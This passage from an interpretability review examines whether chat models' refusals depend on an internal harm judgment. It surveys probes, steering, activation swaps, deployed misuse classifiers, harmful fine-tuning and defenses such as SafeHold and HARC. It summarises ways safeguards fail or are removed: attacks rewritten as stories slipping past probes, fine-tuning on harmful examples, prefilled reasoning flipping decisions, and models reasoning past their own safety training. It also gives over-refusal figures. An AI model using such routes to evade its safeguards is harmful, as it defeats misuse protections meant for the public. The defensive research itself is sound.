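But a detector of wording would improve in the same way. Much of the moderation dataset consists of posts and passages rather than clear instructions, so the new examples could have taught Latent Guard to recognize what text from that dataset looks like. It would then also flag harmless posts from the dataset. Zhao and colleagues report the improvement only for unsafe text, so their results don't show whether Latent Guard learned to detect harmfulness or wording.

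One pair of examples from the hate category favors the wording explanation. The Qwen2 version gave one of its lowest harm scores to a calmly worded antisemitic passage about capitalism, and one of its highest to a post hoping that a natural disaster would kill atheists. The score may have reflected violent language. But the antisemitic passage contains no request, so whether its low score is an error depends on whether "harmful" covers hateful statements or only harmful requests.

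### Four meanings of a harm label

A harm label can refer to at least four properties. A request may concern a dangerous topic, come from someone who intends harm, violate the provider's policy, or ask for help with something morally wrong. These properties often coincide, but a request can have some without the others.

| Request | Harmful topic | Harmful intent | Policy violation | Moral wrong |
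|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how attackers broke into Equifax in 2017 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Find a bus to my ex's new address so I can threaten her | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a campaign advertisement, for a provider that bans them | No | No | Yes | No |
| Write a message saying I'm ill so I can skip a friend's wedding | No | Arguably | No | Arguably |

Most requests in AdvBench combine alarming topics and words with harmful intent, a policy violation and moral wrong, while those in Alpaca have none of these four properties. A direction computed from these datasets could therefore represent any of the four, or a mixture. XSTest helps to separate alarming topics and words from the other three, but it can't separate those three from each other because its harmless questions generally lack all of them.

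Other datasets use the label differently. Fomin's "malicious" prompts include attempts to extract a password the model was told to protect, which break a rule but need not hurt anyone. CatQA, which Zhao and colleagues used for their category directions, includes political campaigning. The campaigning direction had little effect on the model's judgment of hateful and violent requests, perhaps because campaigning is mainly a policy concern.

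The reply inversion task does not resolve this ambiguity either. Qwen2 responded similarly to steering whether the question was about harm, wrongdoing or ethical standards. This could mean that one general representation influences all three answers. But if the test requests were harmful in every sense or in none, the same answer would be correct for all three questions. Requests like those in the table would be more informative.

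### Probes in deployed misuse classifiers

AI developers now use activation probes to detect misuse, and the probes' labels are closer to policy violations than to harm in general. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude models from jailbreaks. Its training data follow a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, including the model's reply as the model writes it, and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model.

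Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, and it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results suggest that the system is useful in practice, but they provide little evidence about what the probe detects, because ordinary traffic contains few requests about such weapons and the figures combine the probe with another classifier.

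During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, because a single token with a misleadingly high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange. This averaging addresses a problem similar to that of trigger words.

Google DeepMind's tests are more informative about wording. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts supplied "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the Equifax breach worked. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories and used an automated check to confirm that the resulting replies were still harmful.

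The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complex probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to classify the prompt directly.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged hard negatives | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

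A probe that detected only the topic of cybersecurity would flag hard negatives about as often as attacks. The selected probe flagged 91 percent of the short attacks and less than 7 percent of the hard negatives, and even the linear probe separated the two well. Unlike the probes that failed on XSTest, these had hard negatives in their training data. They may still rely partly on phrasing, since a request to explain a past breach is usually worded differently from a request to carry out a new one.

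The story rewrites change the wording of the attacks while keeping the harm, which is close to the control missing from Wang and colleagues' paraphrase experiment. The selected probe missed about five times as many attacks after rewriting, so its performance depends heavily on how a request is presented. But it still caught more than half of the rewritten attacks, which would be surprising if it detected only the wording of ordinary attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifying the prompts directly, also missed more than twice as many after rewriting, so some of the stories were probably harder to recognize as attacks by any method.

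## Whether the refusal decision uses the harm judgment

A chat model could represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and its harm judgment could still cause it to refuse. Similarly, the sensor and siren of a smoke alarm are separate parts, but the sensor normally sets off the siren.

There are three main accounts of how the harm judgment and refusal are related. The first is that refusal depends on the harm judgment. The second is that both respond to the same surface cues, such as alarming words, so they usually occur together even though neither affects the other. The third is that refusal depends on something broader than harm, such as whether the model represents the request as morally wrong. The accounts differ on what should happen when researchers change one thing inside the model and leave the rest alone.

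| Account | Change only the harm judgment | Change only other moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on the harm judgment | Refusal changes | Refusal stays the same |
| Both depend on surface cues | Refusal stays the same | Refusal stays the same |
| Refusal depends on broad moral content | Refusal changes somewhat | Refusal changes |

Models refused some XSTest questions that they represented as harmless, so refusal doesn't always require a judgment that the request is harmful. Ordinary refusals in the same models could still depend on that judgment.

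### Adding the harmfulness direction

When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of them, almost as many as with the refusal direction. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, even at its best layer.

The Llama 3 result counts against the surface-cue account because the researchers changed the activations without changing the words. It doesn't rule that account out, since the harmfulness direction may partly represent alarming vocabulary or refusal itself.

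The weaker results in Qwen2 and Llama 2 are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harm signal, but that this signal alone is sometimes not enough. Suppose a model refuses when $H + S > 1$, where $H$ is the strength of the harm signal and $S$ is the strength of everything else that favors refusal. Steering that adds 0.6 to $H$ makes the model refuse a harmless request with $H = 0$ and $S = 0.5$, but not one with $H = 0$ and $S = 0.2$. It works on only some requests, even though the model uses $H$ for all of them.

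A partial effect could also mean that the direction, which averages over different kinds of harm, is a poor match for the harm signal the model uses. So the size of the effect doesn't reliably show how much ordinary refusals depend on the model's harm judgment. A more direct test would be to subtract the harmfulness direction from the model's representations of harmful requests and check whether it stops refusing them.

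In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) ran a steering test that included random directions on Sarvam-30B, an open-weight reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model often complies in Indian languages with requests it refuses in English. The researchers took requests in Indian languages that the model had answered, and added a harm direction to the newest token at every step while it generated a new reply.

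| Direction added at layer 10 | Requests | Share the model now refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful | 65% |
| Harm | Benign | 4% |
| Random, same length | Harmful | About 13% |

This is better evidence that a harm signal influences refusal than the Llama 3 result. The added vector was about 27 percent as long as the model's normal activations, and random vectors of the same length had much less effect. The difference between harmful and benign requests also fits the threshold model, since a harmful request starts with a higher $H$ and needs a smaller increase to reach the threshold. The exact refusal rate is uncertain, because in a comparison of layers, the same strength at layer 10 produced 80 percent refusals instead of 65.

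In that comparison, the effect of steering also depended on the layer. Steering at layer 8 of the 19-layer model produced refusals for 93 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. The harm signal apparently has to be present before later layers determine the response.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a conflicting result, in which changing a model's "recognition axis" altered its understanding of a request without triggering a refusal. Layer depth may explain the conflict. The paper proposes that recognition and refusal are closely coupled in early layers and separate in deeper ones. If so, steering in a deep layer could change the model's representation of harm too late to affect the reply.

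Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam-30B's weaker refusals in Indian languages are not caused by a failure to detect harm. Their harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the model represents harm in much the same way across them. But the difference between harmful and benign requests was only about 60 to 67 percent as large in the Indian languages as in English. If refusal requires a strong enough harm signal, weaker detection could explain part of the gap in refusals.

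### Swapping activations between matched requests

Steering adds a vector that the model might never produce by itself. Interchange patching avoids this by using activations from the model's own runs. Researchers start with two requests that differ only in the property of interest, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. They run the model on both, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and let that run continue. If copying from the embezzlement run makes the model more likely to refuse the honest request, the copied activation contains information that affects refusal.

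Researchers can also swap only part of an activation. Let $h_A$ be the activation for the honest request, $h_B$ the activation for the embezzlement request, and $P$ an operation that keeps only the component along chosen directions. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_A + P\,(h_B - h_A).$$

If $P$ keeps everything, $h'$ equals $h_B$. If $P$ keeps only the harm direction, the honest request receives the other request's harm signal, and everything else about it stays the same.

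*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses swaps to look for the parts of a model that connect detecting sensitive content with refusing. The study covers politically sensitive questions as well as harmful requests, so part of its evidence concerns censorship. An earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), calls this connection "routing" and argues that models learn it separately from detection. Frank reports that probes identified politically sensitive questions with 94 to 99 percent accuracy in four models, although one model mostly answered in Chinese with propaganda and another mostly answered accurately.

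Frank swapped the activations of individual attention heads, the units within an attention component that each move information between tokens. He compared runs on a sensitive prompt and a harmless counterpart, whose ordinary answer the model is less likely to give when the prompt is sensitive. To test whether a head was necessary for this gap, he replaced its activation in the sensitive run with the one from the harmless run and measured how much of the gap closed. To test whether it was sufficient, he made the reverse swap and measured how much of the gap appeared. In each of three models, he identified a "gate" head that seemed to start the refusal process. He then switched off the gate and checked whether later heads contributed less to refusal.

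| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads weakened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small. In an initial test of written replies, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 prompts with or without its gate head, and still refused 18 of them after an intervention on 26 heads. The gate head may help start a refusal, but the model can refuse without it.

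Reblitz-Richardson found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B. It took 67 attention heads to account for 80 percent of the heads' specific contribution to refusal, and none of the ten most important simply copied the harm signal. If the harm judgment affects refusal, it probably does so through many small contributions.

### The rank sweep on OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson also used interchange patching to test what kind of information affects refusal. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral character, and a moral subspace, which is a set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. The rank is the number of directions swapped, starting with the one that varies most between morally loaded and neutral text.

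There were two outcomes, both measured from activations at the token where the model's reply begins. One was the projection onto the refusal direction. The other was the projection onto a direction that separates moral approval from disapproval. For each outcome, the transfer at rank $k$ is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change after swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change after swapping everything}}.$$

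A transfer of 0.24 means that swapping the moral directions alone reproduced 24 percent of the full effect.

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding directions beyond the third kept increasing transfer to moral judgment, but transfer to refusal leveled off. Swapping only the harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, close to the level reached with more directions, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that OLMo-3's refusal uses the harm-related part of moral content but not the rest.

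The result supports a link between harm and refusal, but "harm only" overstates it. At rank 16, the moral subspace accounted for 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Some of the rest may still concern harm, because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, but that direction reproduced only a third of the full effect. Most of the effect therefore came from other differences between the requests, such as other aspects of harm, their topic or the remaining differences in wording within each pair. The surface-cue account could explain a large part of it.

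The harm direction may not account for all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal. On the original 23 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the subspace and swapped what remained. This had about half the effect on refusal of swapping the whole subspace. The effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so it may not be real, but the data don't rule out a role for moral content beyond harm.

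The contrast between refusal and moral judgment is uncertain too, because the published interval for the difference between their transfers, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson had predicted that this number of pairs would be too small and estimates that about 140 would be enough. The judgment figures also come from one fixed set of pairs, while the refusal figures use the original 23 pairs, 19 later ones or all 42, so the two columns aren't based on exactly the same swaps.

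OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for this test because it often doesn't refuse harmful requests. It refused only about 17 percent of requests at the most severe level of a series with increasingly harmful intent, and about 62 percent of another set of harmful requests. The sweep also measured movement along the refusal direction rather than whether the model refused. The work has a single author, and OLMo-3 is the only model with a full sweep of this kind.

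A separate experiment on OLMo-3 further complicates the conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction at a time from the layer 16 activations while the model responded to 100 harmful requests.

| Direction removed | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Moral judgment | 74 |
| Refusal | 78 |
| Random (five tries) | 62 each time |

Removing the judgment direction caused 12 new refusals, whereas it should have made no difference if refusal ignored moral judgment. But removing the refusal direction, which should have reduced refusals, increased them. It changed the outcome for half the requests, 33 of them toward refusal and 17 toward compliance. A different method eliminated refusals on the same kind of requests by editing the model's weights to remove the refusal direction. Until someone explains why the two methods disagree, the effect of removing the judgment direction is only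 weak evidence that moral judgment contributes to refusal.

### The same question in other models

Reblitz-Richardson ran smaller swapping experiments on two other models and compared directions in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal, harm direction only | Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Refusal uses harm |
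| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Refusal uses broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 | Unresolved |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Refusal uses harm (correlation only) |

In Llama-3.1, the moral subspace affected refusal about as much as it affected moral judgment, and much more than the harm direction alone did. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Both results favor the broader account for this model. But the harm direction still reproduced more than half of the full effect on refusal, so harm matters in Llama as well.

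The contrast with OLMo-3 is less clear than it looks in the table, because the figures come from different layers. Reblitz-Richardson tested Llama at layer 12 because its refusal decision seems to form before layer 16, the layer used for OLMo-3. At layer 12, OLMo-3's transfers were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for moral judgment. This gap of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.12 that left the Qwen2.5 result unresolved. OLMo-3's refusal still depended less on the moral subspace than Llama's did, but the harm-only pattern is clear mainly at layer 16.

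The evidence for a link in GPT-OSS is that the refusal direction during reasoning is more similar to the harm direction (cosine 0.49) than to other moral content (0.13). This similarity doesn't show that one affects the other. Removing directions didn't settle the question either, because removing any single direction either left some refusals or made the text incoherent.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as GPT-OSS, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to recognize harm but also to find reasons not to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that the reasoning affects whether they refuse. When they fixed the reasoning text and let the model finish from there, its decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate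 a stronger model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused.

Reblitz-Richardson changed GPT-OSS's decisions by writing the start of its reasoning. After text arguing that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. After text arguing that a harmful request was legitimate, it complied in six of ten cases, and in five of ten in a repeat of the experiment. The samples are small, but they show that the model's initial reaction to a request does not always determine whether it refuses.

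The published examples of the inserted text both describe how harmful the request is and state whether the model should answer it. The model may therefore have revised its judgment of harm or simply followed the stated decision, so these results do not show whether refusal follows the harm judgment. Inserting the description of harm and the decision separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

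In other cases where reasoning leads a model to comply, it is also unclear whether the model comes to see the request as less harmful or still sees it as harmful and complies anyway. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that reasoned their way around their safety training without any adversarial prompt. It links this partly to the models perceiving the request as less harmful as they reasoned, which we would expect if refusal depended on the harm judgment.

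*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a pattern that looks more like the model ignoring its harm judgment. The researchers trained a probe to produce a refusal score and applied it throughout the reasoning. The score dropped abruptly at the last tokens in reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, but dropped little or not at all in models that did better. The paper describes this drop as a change from intending to refuse to intending to comply.

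But the probe may measure recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. Its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so refusal and harmful subject matter again occurred together. The high score during the reasoning could mean that the model recognized harm but never prepared to refuse. The late drop would then resemble the shift from harm to refusal between the last instruction token and the last template token in chat models.

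Written reasoning is another source of evidence about how models come to comply. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces by four open-weight models. One of its 16 labels, "refusal suppression", covers sentences in which the model recognizes that it should refuse and continues anyway. Another, "constraint reframing", covers sentences that recast the request as permissible. The first corresponds roughly to overriding a harm judgment, and the second to changing it.

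The labels are useful for describing these failures but don't identify their causes. Some labels depend on what the model does next. For example, a statement that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows, so neither label can independently predict whether the model will comply. The researchers also selected only traces that contained harm, so the dataset cannot show how often a model recognizes a risk and then refuses.

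One proposed reason for overriding a harm judgment is that the model is too eager to please the user. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on flattering replies, using an intervention that limited how much flattery they learned. In the largest model, this reduced excessive flattery and validation by 62 percent compared with ordinary training, but increased refusals of direct harmful requests by only 2.1 percent. In the smallest model, refusals fell. The researchers did not measure harm recognition, and they note that it remains a hypothesis that models knowingly comply with harmful requests to please the user.

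Reasoning models also refuse less often when they have to infer the harmful purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared requests stated outright with the same requests split into fragments that the model had to find and combine. When no extra text surrounded the requests, the models responded safely to 100 percent of the explicit ones but only 52 to 60 percent of the fragmented ones, depending on the kind of inference required.

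This gap fits the surface-cue account, since splitting a request removes the familiar wording that might trigger a refusal. The gap would also appear if the models failed to put the fragments together, or if they recognized the harmful purpose too late to affect the reply. Measuring the harm signal just after the combined request appears in the reasoning would help separate these explanations. If the signal is as strong there as for an explicit request and the model still complies, the problem is how the model uses the harm judgment.

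## What safety training and later fine-tuning change

Pretrained models rarely refuse anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared several model families at successive stages of training. The pretrained models produced toxic text and complied with harmful requests, which their instruction-tuned versions reliably refused. Instruction tuning also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

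Models learn to refuse mostly after pretraining, but they could learn to recognize harm earlier, since pretraining text often describes crimes, weapons and their consequences. Safety training might simply teach a model to refuse when an existing harm signal is strong enough. If so, further training could break the link between that signal and refusal without removing the signal.

### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3

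Comparing copies of the same model from different points in its training can show when each representation forms. Ai2, which developed OLMo-3, publishes such copies, called checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace and the refusal direction across these checkpoints.

The moral subspace came from three collections of text: stories about everyday choices, fables, and short statements about people's conduct. Each collection gave a difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts. In a typical pair, one woman returns extra change to a cashier and the other only counts her change.

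The contrast used to find the refusal direction gave a possible precursor of refusal when applied to the pretrained model. The table shows how similar each representation was to its later form.

| Comparison | Moral subspace | Refusal direction or precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint measured and the end of pretraining | 0.869 | 0.93 |
| End of pretraining and after safety training | 0.757 | 0.155 |

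The moral subspace formed early. Its cosine similarity to its final pretrained form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the cosine to 0.757. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning barely changed the cosine.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes from the 0.999 for moral content and the 0.155 for refusal that the model inherits its moral comprehension from pretraining, while safety training builds refusal almost from scratch. But the 0.999 comes from comparing two models from the end of pretraining, and the 0.155 from comparing a pretrained model with a chat model. The refusal precursor also settled during pretraining. Its cosine with its final pretrained form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, although these measurements began later in pretraining than those for the moral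 subspace.

It is fairer to compare the cosine of 0.757 for the moral representation with the 0.155 for the refusal direction, since both measure the change from the pretrained model to the chat model. By squared cosine, about 57 percent of the moral representation carried over, compared with about 2 percent of the refusal direction. The 0.155 is about twice the 95th percentile for unrelated directions, so the pretrained model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The precursor moved no closer to the eventual refusal direction late in pretraining, when the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

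"Precursor of refusal" may be the wrong name for what Reblitz-Richardson measured in the pretrained model. That model seldom refuses, so the direction mostly reflects other differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as how harmful they are, their topics and their wording. The low cosine then shows that safety training changed what separates these prompts at the template token. This is consistent with training adding a refusal signal there, but the template was probably unfamiliar to the pretrained model, so the model's activations at that token may have had little meaning.

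*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the effect of removing the refusal direction at successive OLMo checkpoints. Removal did almost nothing to the pretrained model, but that model rarely refused to begin with. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the test prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals. Removal had a larger effect at later checkpoints, even though the direction barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to set the refusal direction, and later stages mostly keep it. The checkpoints differ in their data and training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

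These results leave open when the harm judgment forms, because Reblitz-Richardson tracks the moral subspace and refusal over training but not the harm direction. The moral subspace differs from the harm direction in that it is derived from descriptions of conduct rather than from requests. The two overlap moderately in OLMo-3, but in GPT-OSS about 85 percent of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace.

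Even for moral content, "comprehension" may be too strong a word. A probe separated moral from neutral text with 100 percent accuracy at every checkpoint, including the earliest, when the model was barely trained. The probe may therefore rely only on which words are present.

### Training a chat model to comply

Harmful fine-tuning removes refusals from a model that already has them. Zhao and colleagues trained chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted harmful requests outside this set, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

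This result is expected if refusal is a learned response to a harm signal that exists independently of it. Zhao and colleagues connect the result to Zhou and colleagues' (2023) hypothesis that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly shapes the form of their replies. The fine-tuning rewarded only compliant replies, so it did not directly push the model to represent the requests differently.

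However, the published scores cover only harmful requests. If the scores for harmless requests had risen, a stable score for harmful ones would not show that the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, included harmless requests in a similar test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples. Afterward, 97 to 98 percent of the harmful cybersecurity requests they tested succeeded. They then trained probes on activations at the final prompt token to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the late layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

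At that token, a probe on an ordinary chat model can succeed by detecting the coming refusal. A model that complies with nearly everything rarely refuses, so these probes must have relied mostly on something else. That could be harm or a difference in wording between the harmful and harmless requests.

Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so high accuracy doesn't show that the harm representation stayed the same. OLMo-3's moral subspace rotated by 40 degrees during fine-tuning while its probe remained perfectly accurate. If fine-tuning rotates the harm direction similarly, a new probe can still find it, but later layers that relied on the old direction may receive a weaker signal, which would reduce the harm judgment's influence on refusal.

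### What happens to the refusal signal

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that some of the refusal signal may survive harmful fine-tuning, which complicates the simple account that fine-tuning erases this signal and leaves the harm judgment alone. At the last template token, they took the difference between the fine-tuned model's representations of harmful requests it now accepted and harmless requests it accepted. Because the model accepted both groups, the refusal signal should have cancelled out. But adding the difference to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates. These rates were only slightly lower when the model had trained on more examples.

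The refusal signal may survive but be too weak to cause a refusal by itself. Steering could still work because it adds the direction at many tokens, while the model's own signal may be strong at only a few. Alternatively, the difference may represent harm, which remains at the template token and can also produce refusals when researchers add enough of it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

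Fine-tuning can also leave the start of a refusal intact and change what comes next. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different set of harmful examples, these about cyberattacks, and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For every request, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.3 to opening with a refusal.

| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
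|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 opened with a refusal and then provided harmful content. The activations at the last template token might have looked like those of a model about to refuse, which would have been correct only for the start of the reply. A model can therefore begin to refuse and then comply, so refusal is not a single decision made before the reply. Studies that measure only the first token, or count stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", would miss this failure.

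The effects of harmful fine-tuning also spread beyond the subject of the training data. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one general. The general set weakened the model's refusal of requests for malicious code more than either code set did. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that training which weakens refusal in one area may weaken it in others, because different kinds of harm share much the same refusal direction. The result fits that suggestion, but the three sets differed in other ways, such as the style of their replies.

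Tian and colleagues used these findings to design SafeHold, a defense for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. While the model trains on a customer's data, SafeHold also trains it on eight fixed safety prompts. One part of this training keeps the probabilities for the first token of the reply close to the original model's, and the other teaches complete refusals. Attack success was on average 72 percentage points lower than with undefended fine-tuning, and the models refused only 2.7 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. SafeHold's training objective covers only the model's output, so it preserved refusal without directly protecting the model's representations of harm.

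### Training both directions together

Chua and colleagues' analysis of jailbreaks suggested that many attacks suppress either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction while the other stays active. They therefore developed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which trains a model to activate both directions on every harmful input.

For each training prompt, HARC measures the cosine $p_h$ between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and the cosine $p_r$ between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. If the prompt has a harmful label, the loss is

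$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_h) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_r).$$

This is a hinge loss, which penalizes a cosine below the target of 0.5 and has no effect once the cosine reaches it. A harmful prompt with $p_h = 0.6$ and $p_r = 0.1$ has a loss of $0 + 0.4 = 0.4$, so training strengthens only its refusal signal. If the prompt has a harmless label, the loss penalizes any positive activation along either direction:

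$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_h) + \max(0,\, p_r).$$

HARC applies the same losses to the reply, using the reply-side harmfulness and refusal directions. This is meant to catch requests that the model recognizes as harmful only once it begins to answer.

Two further terms act on the text that the model writes. One trains it to produce a refusal for each harmful prompt. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's on replies to harmless prompts. It is zero when they are identical. The full loss is

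$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + L_{\text{refusal text}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The last term has a large weight because the researchers think fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities most easily. HARC trains a set of added weights about 1 percent the size of the original model. It applies the direction losses to at most four layers (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B). The directions shift as the model changes, so HARC recomputes them every 200 steps and blends the new estimates with the old.

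"Coupling" describes the aim of the training better than its loss, which is the sum of two independent terms, one for each direction. Training on a prompt labeled harmful raises the refusal signal whether or not the model's own harm signal is active. The loss therefore does not require the model to use its harm judgment when it refuses, although the model might learn to do so because harm recognition and refusal now occur together more reliably.

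After training, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later layers. In Llama, persona-framed and reworded jailbreaks moved closer to ordinary harmful prompts along both directions. The method trained both directions to activate on harmful prompts, so these results mainly show that the training met its objective and generalized to attacks it had not included.

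### What refusal examples teach

The most informative comparison is with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Both methods used the same harmful requests, paired with refusals, and the same harmless conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce all the replies, including the helpful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Mean attack score | Refused harmless XSTest questions | Refused harmless CoCoNot requests |
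|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.275 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.081 |

The attack success rate that Chua and colleagues report is a rescaled average rating. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers subtracted 1 from the mean and divided by 4. A score of 0.157 therefore means an average rating of about 1.6, not that 15.7 percent of the attacks succeeded.

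Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much harder to attack, but it more than doubled refusals of XSTest's harmless questions, even though the training data included helpful replies to harmless requests. A likely cause is that the training examples did not determine which feature of a request should trigger a refusal. If ordinary conversations seldom contain alarming words, a rule of refusing requests that contain them would fit nearly all the examples but lead to wrong refusals on XSTest. The same ambiguity will matter for weak labels, some of which are wrong.

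HARC also replaced imitation of the helpful replies to harmless prompts with the KL term. Comparing it with training on refusal examples therefore doesn't establish that refusal examples teach a model to refuse more, while HARC teaches it to refuse what it judges harmful. Chua and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, using three of the four attacks, so the attack scores differ from those above.

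| Training | Attack score, Llama | XSTest refusals, Llama | Attack score, Qwen | XSTest refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Refusal text and KL term | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| The same, with prompt directions | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| The same, with reply directions | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

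Most of HARC's reduction in over-refusal comes from the KL term. Used without any direction losses, this term accounts for about 85 percent of the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and HARC in Llama and 78 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. It keeps the model close to its original behavior on harmless prompts, which limits new refusals of those prompts regardless of how the model represents harm.

The gain in robustness came from the direction losses. Adding the KL term alone made both models easier to attack than ordinary fine-tuning did. Adding the direction losses then cut the attack score by about half in Llama and by more than half in Qwen. The prompt losses reduced over-refusal a little further, but the reply losses by themselves did not.

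This is reasonable evidence that training on internal directions adds something that training on refusal text does not, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from pairing harm with refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test the hinge losses with the refusal direction alone, or with arbitrary directions that separate the same prompts. Either version would also give the model extra training on which inputs are harmful. Their refusal direction may partly represent harm, so both losses may train the same distinction at two positions.

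Steering could test the claimed mechanism more directly. If HARC makes refusal depend more on the harm judgment, subtracting the harmfulness direction from the model's activations on a harmful request should prevent more refusals after the training than before it. Subtracting random directions of equal length should not produce this increase.

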